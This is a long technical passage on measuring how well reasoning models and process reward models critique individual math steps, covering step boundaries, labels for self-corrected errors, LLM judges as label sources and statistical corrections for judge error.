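A joint critic's verdicts also affect which steps it has to judge next. Suppose a model working out 7 × 8 + 6 writes "7 × 8 = 54". If the critic catches the mistake, the model can correct the step to "7 × 8 = 56". If the critic misses it, the next step will probably be "54 + 6 = 60", and the critic will probably accept that as well.

This distorts the detection rate. If two traces each contain the slip and the critic catches it in only one, it has caught half of the original slips. But the traces contain three wrong steps (54 twice and 60 once), and the critic has caught one of them, so its detection rate by steps is 33%. If a critic's misses lead to more wrong steps, its detection rate understates how often it catches a new error.

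Xu and colleagues deleted the critiques afterwards so that they could run seven separate PRMs on the same steps, but the critiques had already influenced those steps. In the example, a PRM would receive "7 × 8 = 54" followed directly by "7 × 8 = 56", because the objection to 54 was in the deleted critique. It would have to infer that the second line replaces the first. This puts the PRMs at a disadvantage whenever the objection to a step appears only in a critique.

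It is unclear how strongly critiques influence later steps in practice. Xu and colleagues' model solved nearly the same number of problems with its critiques switched off, so the critiques may have changed few later steps, or changed them without affecting the answers.

### Where a step begins and ends

ProcessBench has standardised steps, but in joint generation the model decides where each step ends, because it writes a critique at that point. Xu and colleagues' model ends a step at each blank line. Its steps on AIME 2024 average about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one step in the lottery trace consists only of "Yes, that seems correct."

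Other researchers use far longer steps. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, trained a model to divide its reasoning by meaning. On the same contest problems, they report about 26 steps per trace and 500 tokens per step. Their published precision and recall on their step-level test set imply that at least 38% of its steps were wrong, twice the rate in Xu and colleagues' traces. The models and the labelling also differed, but a 500-token step has many more chances to contain a mistake than a 24-token step.

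Short steps can raise a critic's score without improving its critiques. Suppose a trace has eight correct steps and two wrong ones, and the critic accepts six of the correct steps and rejects one of the wrong ones. Its acceptance accuracy is 75%, its error detection rate is 50%, and its balanced F1 is 60%. If we add ten short correct steps like "Yes, that seems correct", and the critic accepts them all, acceptance accuracy rises to 89% and balanced F1 to 64%, though the critic has caught no more errors. Xu and colleagues warn that most PRMs work with longer steps than their model does, so readers should not take their comparison as evidence that their model beats PRMs step for step.

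There is no agreed definition of a step. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends, and a PRM may penalise valid reasoning just because a line break split it. *BRIAR* (2026) avoids relying on the model's own divisions by cutting each AIME trace into eight segments of equal length, but these cuts can also fall in the middle of a thought.

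Re-dividing a joint trace also separates the critiques from the steps they were written for. If 250 steps are grouped into eight segments, each segment contains about 31 verdicts, and the evaluator has to choose a rule for combining them. The obvious rule, rejecting a segment if the critic rejected any step in it, would reject nearly every segment if rejections were spread evenly, because Xu and colleagues' model rejected 24% of its steps on AIME 2024.

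Step boundaries may matter less for choosing among finished answers. Yang and colleagues had four PRMs pick one of ten solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, with the solutions divided either at blank lines or at phrases that signal reflection. No PRM's number of correct picks differed by more than one out of 30 between the two methods. This small test shows only that the picks were about equally good, not that the step scores agreed.

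### Steps that the model takes back

The most serious mismatch is in how errors that a model makes and then corrects are handled. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the statements in reasoning traces depend on one another, finds that 79.6% of errors have no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% feed into an answer that is still correct. The model explicitly retracts some of these errors and abandons others. A step-labelling method therefore needs a rule for the steps that follow an error.

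Here is a complete trace for 7 × 8 + 6, with the critic's verdicts and three possible sets of labels. First-error labels mark only the earliest wrong step, as in ProcessBench. Independent labels record whether each step is right, regardless of earlier steps. Prefix labels record, for each step, whether the trace contains any error up to that point.

| Step | Critic's verdict | First-error label | Independent label | Prefix label |
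|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Work out 7 × 8, then add 6." | accept | correct | correct | no error so far |
| 2. "7 × 8 = 54" | reject | first error | wrong | contains an error |
| 3. "7 × 8 = 56" | accept | none | correct | contains an error |
| 4. "56 + 6 = 62" | accept | none | correct | contains an error |

All four verdicts are sensible. With first-error labels, the critic gets full credit for rejecting step 2, but a critic that also rejected steps 3 and 4 would get the same credit because those steps have no labels. First-error scoring therefore cannot show whether a critic recognises a repair. It also counts the whole trace as flawed, although the answer of 62 is right and follows from the corrected step.

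With independent labels, the sensible critic accepts all three correct steps and rejects the one wrong step, so its balanced F1 is 100%. The stubborn critic accepts only one of the three correct steps and scores 50%.

Prefix labels reverse this result. The sensible critic accepts step 1, the only step now labelled correct, but rejects only one of the three steps labelled as containing an error. Its detection rate is therefore 33% and its balanced F1 is 50%. The stubborn critic scores 100% because it rejects all three, including the true statement "7 × 8 = 56".

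*The Weakest Link Tells It All* formalizes prefix labels. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain a logical error and 0 if they don't. Then y(t + 1) ≥ y(t), because adding a step cannot remove an earlier error. The paper calls this property error monotonicity. The definition is consistent, but the label for step 3 indicates whether an error has occurred by then, whereas the critic was judging whether step 3 itself is right. In a solution without self-correction, the two usually agree because later steps tend to build on the error. The paper limits its main argument to such solutions.

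An appendix to the same paper suggests judging reasoning with backtracking only by the conclusions that the model still relies on. It treats the reasoning as a graph in which each conclusion points back to the statements that support it, and each step can add or delete conclusions. In the example, step 3 replaces "7 × 8 = 54" with 56, so the graph contains an error after step 2 but not after step 3, which matches the independent labels. If the model had instead continued with "54 + 6 = 60", the error would have remained in the graph. The proposal is only conceptual, and an evaluator would still have to decide when a model has really withdrawn a claim, since "Wait, is that 54?" might be a withdrawal or only a pause.

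Yang and colleagues turned a similar idea into two labelling rules. Under "error propagation", a step counts as wrong if it builds on earlier mistakes without correcting them or trying a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step counts as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. By these rules, step 3 is correct and "54 + 6 = 60" is wrong. This seems right for a joint critic, which should accept repairs but reject results that depend on uncorrected errors.

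They also tested how existing PRMs handle repairs, using two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the model had later corrected. Each PRM judged a much smaller share of the second set correct.

| PRM | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

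Yang and colleagues conclude that PRMs are less effective on reasoning with reflection. That may be true, but the test counts a repaired solution as correct, so a PRM loses credit for rejecting it even if the PRM found a real error and the rejection would be right under prefix labels.

Other recent work defines errors differently. BRIAR counts a segment as a critical error only if it introduces a new flaw, so "54 + 6 = 60" would not count. It labels reflection separately and counts a reflection as successful only if it turns a trace heading for a wrong answer into one that reaches the right answer. *AbductionBench* (2026) treats unresolved contradictions and backtracks alike as claims that turn out to be wrong, and separates them by whether the model noticed. The judge has to see the whole trace because only later steps show whether the model ever corrected the claim. Full access is therefore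 useful for labeling, even though the joint critic never has it.

Labels that depend on the final answer have the opposite weakness, because they can mark step 2, "7 × 8 = 54", as correct. If the model later fixes the error and reaches 62, the right answer counts as evidence for the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by finding successful continuations that explicitly correct the step and counting them as failures when labelling it.

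Some output formats make withdrawals easier to identify. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), each step is an ordinary solution step, a signal that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected version of that step. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model issues an explicit command to go back to an earlier point. The software can then either keep that command in the model's context or delete the failed branch. Deleting the branch leaves a clean line of reasoning but removes the record of the error and of the model catching it, so an evaluator would need a log of the deleted steps to score the critic.

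### What a benchmark score still measures

A joint model's score on ProcessBench would measure how well it finds errors in other models' finished solutions, which is one of the skills it needs. Because the test set is fixed, the score is also useful for comparing versions of the model. If a model's detection rate on its own steps rises from 30% to 60% during training, its critiques may have improved, or its errors may have become more obvious. Better critiques are the more likely explanation if its ProcessBench score also rises, but more obvious errors become a serious possibility if that score stays the same.

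A ProcessBench score would not show how the whole system performs. A model that wrongly believes cos θ = cos(180° − θ) may use it in a step and then approve that step in its critique, even if it catches most of the mistakes that other models make. A model may also flag an error correctly and then carry on with the wrong number. Neither failure would lower its score. Finding these failures requires the model's own traces and labels for their steps. Xu and colleagues got those labels from another language model.

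## Judge models as the source of step labels

A judge label is a strong language model's verdict on a reasoning step that has no human verdict. Xu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5-mini to label steps. Judge labels are cheap enough to collect for every step of every new trace, but some are wrong, and the harm depends on which steps are mislabelled. Stepwise Think-Critique shows this unusually well because it gives full counts of verdicts, and a second judge relabelled one of its five problem sets.

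### How the model learned to critique

For the first stage of training, Xu and colleagues had the base model, DS-Qwen-1.5B, write one solution to each of 10,000 problems and had GPT-5 critique every step. They checked the final answers with a program and discarded any trace in which GPT-5 had misjudged the final answer. They also removed overlong and badly formatted traces, which left 5,056. The base model then learned to imitate these traces, including the critiques. The filter checked only GPT-5's verdict on the final answer, so GPT-5's verdicts on the earlier steps went into the training data unchecked.

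Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and training made the text of the better-rewarded attempts more likely. There were three rewards:

- The reasoning reward is 1 if the final answer is right.
- The critique reward is 1 if the model's score for its own final answer matches whether that answer is right. A model that answers wrongly and then scores its answer 0 earns this reward.
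- The format reward is the share of steps followed by a well-formed critique, and it has a small weight.

The critique reward affects only the critique tokens. Otherwise, when an attempt reached a wrong answer and then correctly rejected it, the reward would reinforce the faulty reasoning as well as the correct verdict. The other two rewards apply to all the text, because a critique can influence the next step. Training began without the critique reward, then switched between the reasoning reward and the critique reward every 40 updates to keep the two goals from interfering with each other.

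A trace can contain 250 critiques, and all of them receive the reward given for the last one. No reward depends directly on the verdicts on intermediate steps, so if the model correctly rejects step 31 but misjudges its final answer, the correct rejection is penalised too. Xu and colleagues expect the earlier critiques to improve anyway, just as rewarding final answers improves the reasoning that leads to them.

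### What the critique reward changed

The team also trained a version without the critique reward to isolate its effect. The table gives averages, in percent, over five sets of maths and science problems. GPT-5-mini labelled the steps, and a program checked the final answers.

| Version | Steps: acceptance | Steps: detection | Steps: balanced F1 | Answers: acceptance | Answers: detection | Answers: balanced F1 |
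|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 94.3 | 31.1 | 45.9 | 98.8 | 11.4 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 93.9 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 95.7 | 21.2 | 34.3 |
| Full training | 85.1 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 89.8 | 42.6 | 56.1 |

(Each F1 is the mean of five separate F1 scores, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the two averages beside it.)

Ordinary reinforcement learning left the step critiques almost unchanged. Adding the critique reward raised the detection rate by 26 points on steps and 21 points on final answers, but it lowered acceptance accuracy somewhat. The final-answer result is more trustworthy than the step result because it doesn't depend on a judge model.

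The final critic still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It did worst on Minerva, a set of science problems, where it accepted 1,053 of 1,348 wrong answers. About 34% of the answers it accepted there were right, compared with 31% of all the answers it judged, so acceptance was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

The critique reward doesn't seem to have made the model better at solving problems. The base model solved 41.2% on average, the fine-tuned version 39.1%, and the fully trained model 48.4%. Xu and colleagues don't list a solving accuracy for the version without the critique reward, but it works out to 48.8% from their counts of judged answers. (The same calculation matches the published accuracies of the other versions to within about 0.1 points.) The gain over the base model therefore seems to come from the ordinary reward for right answers.

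Writing the critiques while answering didn't help the model either. When a different prompt turned them off, it solved 48.5% of the problems. On the AIME contest problems, the critiques made the reasoning about 44% longer. The added text gives the user information about the steps, and the value of that information depends on how accurate the critiques are.

The team also tried using the step scores as a dense reward, given for each step instead of once at the end. Each step earned credit according to the scores the model gave to the steps after it. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the gain was not robust. It came almost entirely from the two smallest problem sets. On one of these, AMC23, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 64.2%, but the original model scored 62.3%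 when the team measured it again with sixteen times as many attempts, so about half of that gain may be luck.

### The comparison with seven PRMs

Xu and colleagues compared their model with seven PRMs on 1,200 of their model's traces, again treating GPT-5-mini's labels as the truth. Their model had the highest average balanced F1 (67.4%), followed by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (65.9%) and Math-Shepherd (65.0%). The other five PRMs scored between 53.9% and 61.1%.

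The team gave the PRMs one advantage by trying about 200 thresholds for each PRM and keeping the best one for each problem set, which a real user could not do without labels. But the steps were much shorter than most PRMs are designed for, and the team claims only that its own model does well without a tuned threshold.

The lead is also uneven. The small model came first on three problem sets, but the Qwen PRM beat it by 8 points on MATH-500 and by 12 on Minerva. Math-Shepherd did surprisingly well, given that it had the lowest score of any PRM on PRMBench. An average lead of 1.5 points could easily depend on who labelled the steps.

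### What a flag is worth

The AIME 2024 traces contain 60,370 labelled steps.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini says correct | 41,205 | 7,612 |
| GPT-5-mini says wrong | 4,471 | 7,082 |

The critic accepted 41,205 of 48,817 correct steps, an acceptance accuracy of 84.4%, and rejected 7,082 of 11,553 wrong steps, a detection rate of 61.3%. Its balanced F1 is 71.0%. But only 7,082 of the 14,694 steps it rejected were wrong, so its flag precision is 48%. Xu and colleagues do not report flag precision, so this figure and the other precision figures below are calculated from their tables.

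Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model had a balanced F1 of 51.4% on the same problems and a flag precision of 61% (4,102 of its 6,746 flags were on wrong steps). Reinforcement learning raised balanced F1 by 20 points but lowered flag precision by 13. Precision fell on all five problem sets, with the largest drop on MATH-500, from 56% to 43%.

The fine-tuned model raised about 28 flags per trace, of which 11 were false. The fully trained model raised about 61, of which 32 were false. Low precision may help explain why the dense reward failed, since about half of the penalties would have fallen on correct steps.

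All of this assumes that GPT-5-mini's labels are right.

### A second judge

Xu and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. First, they compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on some final answers with whether those answers were actually correct, and the two agreed about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that the step labels are accurate, because a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 88% of the time on MATH-500, and a judge that does well on final answers may do worse on the steps before them.

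Second, they had Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, relabel the AIME steps. The two judges agreed on 88.1% of them. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong and Claude marked 10.1%, and random labeling at those rates would produce about 75% agreement.

Measured against Claude's labels, GPT-5-mini accepts 88.3% of the correct steps and detects 86.4% of the wrong ones. It therefore misses about one in seven of the errors Claude found, although the paper describes it as a conservative judge that flags too much but almost never misses such an error. Its flags are a bigger problem, because Claude considers 55% of the steps that GPT-5-mini calls wrong to be correct.

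Under Claude's labels, the critic's scores look like this:

| Judge | Error base rate | Acceptance accuracy | Detection rate | Balanced F1 | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 19.1% | 84.4% | 61.3% | 71.0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.1% | 80.1% | 64.4% | 71.4% | 27% |

Balanced F1 differs by only 0.4 points between the two judges' labels, but flag precision differs much more. About half of the critic's flags are correct under GPT-5-mini's labels, while Claude's labels imply a precision of about 27%. Under Claude's labels, 101 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. The critic rejects 65 of these and 179 of the 899 correct steps, so 65 of its 244 flags are correct.

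Some of the disagreement probably concerns steps that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find how many battalions an army can form if the battle "demands" 4 soldiers of one class and 8 of another. The model wrote that the army must send a force that "meets or exceeds" this demand. Its critic rejected the step because the force must not be larger, and GPT-5-mini agreed. The answer requires that reading, but the model's sentence fairly describes what a demand usually means. In another trace, the model restated a description of a radio telescope array when the question was only about a single dish. The critic rejected this as irrelevant, and Xu and colleagues count the rejection as a success. A judge asked only about correctness could reasonably have accepted the step.

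Pandit and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's judgments against human labels on a different task, Hard2Verify, and found that it accepted 94.8% of the correct steps and rejected 67.3% of the wrong ones. Its main fault there was missing errors, whereas on the AIME traces, according to Claude, its main fault was objecting too often. The contrast could arise because Hard2Verify's proofs are harder, or because its rules count every step built on an earlier error as wrong. In either case, a judge's error rate can differ from one task to another.

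### When the critic and the judge make the same mistakes

The critic was trained using GPT-5 and graded by GPT-5-mini. If both models misjudge the same kinds of steps, the critic may have learned those mistakes from GPT-5 and been marked correct for repeating them.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favours a student model trained on data from a teacher model related to the judge. The average leakage score was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model, 8.9% when they were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. These scores are based on preferences between responses, not verdicts on steps, so the effect may differ in size for step labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined verdicts on correctness. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted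 wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

The published figures for the AIME traces allow a rough test of whether the critic and GPT-5-mini err together. If Claude's labels are taken as the truth, the critic rejects 64.4% of the wrong steps and 19.9% of the correct ones. Of the steps that GPT-5-mini calls wrong, 45% are wrong and 55% are correct. If the critic's errors were independent of GPT-5-mini's, the critic would reject about 0.45 × 64.4% + 0.55 × 19.9% = 40% of the steps that GPT-5-mini calls wrong, but it rejected 61.3%.

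The critic's balanced F1 is almost the same against GPT-5-mini's labels (71.0%) as against Claude's (71.4%) because the critic often rejects the same correct steps that GPT-5-mini does. Label errors normally lower a critic's score, because it loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. If the critic's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-5-mini's, its balanced F1 against GPT-5-mini's labels would have been about 53%. The critic rejected at least half of the steps that GPT-5-mini labels wrong and Claude labels correct, but at most 16% of those that both label correct.

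*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a study of medical diagnostic models, recommends calculating the best and worst scores a model could get from an imperfect labeller, depending on how much their errors overlap. For this critic, a true detection rate of 64.4% could have appeared as anywhere from 27% to 88% under GPT-5-mini's labels, and the judge's error rates alone are not enough to narrow that range.

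Shared lineage is only one possible explanation for the overlap. Any strict reader might object to steps like the one about the army, and Claude may have missed some real errors that both other models caught. Reinforcement learning may also have weakened GPT-5's influence, since the critique reward came from the true answers and not from a GPT model. Training the same critic on another company's critiques and scoring it with both judges could test this. Rescoring the seven PRMs with Claude's labels would also help, because the small model's narrow lead over them is based only on GPT-5-mini's labels.

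Judge models tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

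Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors agreed with one another more than with the human labels. So when Claude and GPT-5-mini give a step the same label, both may be wrong. Their disagreements are more informative, since at least one must be wrong or using a different standard.

### Correcting judge labels with a human sample

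Evaluators can have people label a small sample of steps to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then use one of two main statistical methods to correct the judge's totals for the rest.

The older one comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that the judge accepts a share A of the correct steps and detects a share D of the wrong ones. If a share e of all steps are truly wrong, the judge will call a share w of them wrong, where

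w = D·e + (1 − A)(1 − e).

The first term covers the real errors that the judge catches and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for e gives

e = (w + A − 1) / (A + D − 1).

When Claude's labels are used in place of human ones, A is 0.883, D is 0.864 and w is 0.192. The corrected error base rate is 0.075 / 0.747, or about 10%, which matches Claude's figure, as expected.

The denominator, A + D − 1, is the score that VerifierBench uses for checkers. If it is close to zero, the judge's verdicts carry little information, and small errors in the estimates of A and D cause large errors in e. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty about A and D. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based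 on uncorrected judge labels almost never did.

The newer method is prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Imagine that humans label 200 randomly chosen steps and call 11% of them wrong. The judge calls 21% of the same 200 steps wrong, but only 19.2% of the full set. The sample probably contains slightly more errors than the full set does, so the estimate should come down a little:

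e = 11% + λ × (19.2% − 21%).

The weight λ reflects how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. The basic method sets λ to 1, and a refinement, PPI++, chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate. For a judge like GPT-5-mini, λ would be about 0.44 and the estimate would be 10.2%. If the judge's labels were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be the one from the human labels alone.

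If the true error rate is 10% and the judge has these error rates, 200 human labels would give roughly the margins of error below. The real margins would be wider, because the calculation treats steps as independent, but steps in the same trace resemble one another.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 points |

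The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. This agrees with a formula that Lee and colleagues derive for when corrected judge labels beat the same number of human ones. If A and D are equal, both must be above about 85% even when half of the items are wrong, and above about 93% when only 10% are. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the two approaches and finds PPI++ more precise in simulations.

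One advantage of the older correction is that the human-labelled sample doesn't need to have the same error rate as the full set, so an evaluator could deliberately collect many wrong steps to measure D well. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared this correction with its own method, which uses the judge's continuous scores. Its method gave intervals about nine times narrower, but was off by up to 14 percentage points when the share of correct items differed between the labelled sample and the test data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 1 point on average.

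*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is an example of careful use. It used a model to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that humans also labelled, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers repeatedly redrew both the papers and the model's error rates. They state that this assumes the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

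### Where the correction breaks down

That assumption fails when the judge and the critic make the same mistakes. The AIME figures, which again treat Claude's labels as the truth, show how badly it can fail.

Correcting the critic's flag precision with the judge's overall error rates slightly increases the error. GPT-5-mini labels 48.2% of the rejected steps as wrong, and the formula turns this into (0.482 + 0.883 − 1) / 0.747, or 49%. The figure from Claude's labels is 27%.

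The same calculation for the accepted steps gives an impossible share of wrong steps, about −3%, because GPT-5-mini labels 9.8% of them wrong, which is less than the 11.7% expected from false alarms alone. An evaluator who rounded the share up to zero would conclude that the critic had caught every error, but by Claude's labels it missed more than a third.

This happens because GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate varies among correct steps. It is 11.7% overall, but at least 29% among the correct steps that the critic rejects and lower among those it accepts, so the formula needs a separate rate for each group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If the posts that are hardest to judge are also the most viewed, error rates from a convenience sample will give the wrong correction.

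A corrected rate can also be negative because there is too little data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because only three labelled items were available to estimate one of the judge's error rates. More labels would have helped there, but they would not help with the AIME traces, where the −3% comes from more than 45,000 steps and the assumption is at fault.

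Using a judge's error rates from another dataset is just as risky. If an evaluator used GPT-5-mini's rates from Hard2Verify, the corrected error base rate for the AIME traces would be about 23%, compared with 10% from Claude's labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) faced this problem when it used a separate set of 288 checked items to correct the difference between two conditions. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from −0.15 to +0.20. A larger set of checked items would narrow that range, but it would not show that the judge has the same error rates on the target data.

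Comparing two models, or two versions of one model, is harder still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at recognizing both correct and wrong answers from Gemma than from Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points (confidence interval −49 to −19). PPI++, which used human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

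The gains from the critique reward may partly reflect differences in judge error, because the fine-tuned and fully trained versions wrote different traces and GPT-5-mini may have made different kinds of mistakes on each. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for every model in a comparison and reporting the difference between them, along with the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues published Claude's labels only for the final version, so it is unclear how much of the rise in step-level detection would remain after accounting for the judge's errors.

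Prediction-powered inference better handles mistakes that the critic and the judge share. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the method's validity depends on how the human-labelled sample was drawn and requires no assumption about how the judge errs. To evaluate a critic, researchers can have humans label random samples of the steps it rejected and the steps it accepted, then correct the estimate for each group separately. If the critic and the judge both reject sound steps, the human labels for the rejected group will show this.

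Suppose humans labeled 300 flagged steps and 300 accepted steps, and the error rates matched those implied by Claude's labels. The estimate of flag precision would be about 27%, give or take 5 points. The detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 78%, because fewer than 5% of the accepted steps are wrong and a sample of 300 would contain only about 14 of them. Adding the judge's labels would narrow both ranges somewhat.

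The human labels can be wrong too, and experts often disagree about difficult steps, as the ProcessBench annotations showed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates, but the method works only if the humans' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Both may miss the same error, such as a case left out of a proof. The step will then still be counted as correct after the correction, and a critic that rightly rejects it will be marked wrong.

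## Labels from final answers, sampled continuations and machine checkers

Researchers can also label steps without having a person or judge model read them. They can let a model continue from a step and see what answer it reaches, infer which steps are bad from many final answers, or have a program check the step. Each method defines "correct" differently, and the differences matter most for steps that a model gets wrong and later fixes.

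### Rollout labels

To get a rollout label, researchers cut a solution off after a step, have a model write several continuations from there, and count how many reach the right final answer. If c of K continuations succeed, the step's score is

score = c / K.

Some researchers use a hard version, which labels the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Both versions need only the right answer to each problem.

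The method became popular with Math-Shepherd, a dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 to avoid the cost of human annotation. Pisano and Navigli (2026) object in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that the method takes a lot of computation and estimates how useful a step is rather than whether the step is correct.

Suppose a model working out 7 × 8 + 6 writes "7 × 8 = 54", and we sample eight continuations from that step. Two continue from 54 and answer 60. The other six change 54 to 56 and answer 62, which is right. The false step therefore scores 6/8 = 0.75, and its hard label is "correct".

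The 0.75 may be a fair estimate of the step's value, but it is a poor measure of whether the step is correct. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem can get a low score. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, all eight will fail about 17% of the time, and the correct step will then get the hard label "wrong".

A step's label depends on which model writes the continuations. If the model never rechecks its work, "7 × 8 = 54" would score near zero. This is a problem for joint generation because training the model can change the labels. Suppose a joint model corrects the error in two of eight continuations before training and in six of eight afterwards. With a cutoff of 0.5, the step's label changes from "wrong" to "correct", and the improved critic loses credit for rightly rejecting the step.

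Sampling continuations also takes a lot of compute when traces have many short steps. Eight continuations for each of the 60,370 AIME steps in Xu and colleagues' test would total about 483,000.

A PRM trained on rollout labels can become very lenient. Pisano and Navigli trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd alone. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, it accepted 96.7% of the sound solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. Labels that mark a step as correct when its error is later repaired would have this effect, although Math-Shepherd's easier problems may also contribute.

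### Separating "recoverable" from "correct"

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* counts a successful continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step it started from. The team collected 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight continuations from each step. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then looked for these corrections. In our example, all six successful continuations correct the step, so they count as failures and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.

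The team used hard labels, so the false step keeps its "correct" label unless the second model catches every repair. If it catches each of the six with a probability of 90%, independently, it catches them all only 53% of the time. A soft score would be less affected, since it would fall to about 0.08 on average. The filter also checks only for explicit corrections, so it would probably miss a continuation that uses 56 without mentioning the correction.

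The team compared the labels with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement rose from 66.5% to 69.3% with the original model writing the continuations, and from 61.0% to 68.2% with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are still low. About 73% of all labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so accepting every step would agree with the human labels more often, unless the test subset has a higher share of errors than the full dataset.

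Filtering cannot fix the label of a correct step whose continuations all failed. To correct such labels, the team trained a PRM on the filtered labels and used it to score the same steps. If a score differed from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaced the label. The team did this for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A confident but wrong score could overwrite a good label, but the team argues that after filtering, a large gap between score and label more often means that the label is bad.

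On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the raw rollout labels averaged 30.4. Filtering raised this to 44.3, and the relabelling rounds raised it to 57.4. (The published acceptance and location rates imply about 47 rather than 44.3.) In one solution, a model factorising 10101 treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The first PRM gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one gave it 35.8.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

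*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a judge model differently, for consensus filtering. The judge labels the same solutions as the rollouts, and the team keeps a solution for training only if both sets of labels agree on where the error is. For "7 × 8 = 54", the rollouts indicate no error but a competent judge rejects the step, so the team discards the solution.

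The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM and 57.4 for the noise-aware one. But it was also trained on more data, about 1.5 million samples compared with their 445,000 and 128,000, so the filter may explain only part of the improvement.

Keeping only the labels on which rollouts and judges agree removes many bad labels, but it also changes which errors remain in the dataset. The two methods will often disagree about errors that models tend to repair, so the filtered dataset should contain few of them, even though a joint critic needs to catch exactly those errors. The filter also keeps a wrong label when both methods miss a mistake, such as an omitted case that doesn't affect the answer.

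### Learning step credit from final answers alone

A PRM can be trained without sampled continuations if it can learn from many finished solutions which steps tend to lead to wrong answers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM this way. For each step t, the PRM outputs p(t), the probability that the solution contains an error by step t. A formula combines these probabilities into one prediction of whether the final answer is right, and training compares that prediction with the actual result.

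Since one error is enough to spoil a solution, the obvious formula is to take the highest p(t). In the team's early trials this failed. The PRM learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last step, where it could see the whole solution, and gave a trivial value everywhere else. It had turned into an ORM. The team therefore used a weighted average, in which steps with higher error probabilities count for more:

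P = Σ w(t) · p(t), where w(t) = exp(p(t)/α) / Σ exp(p(j)/α).

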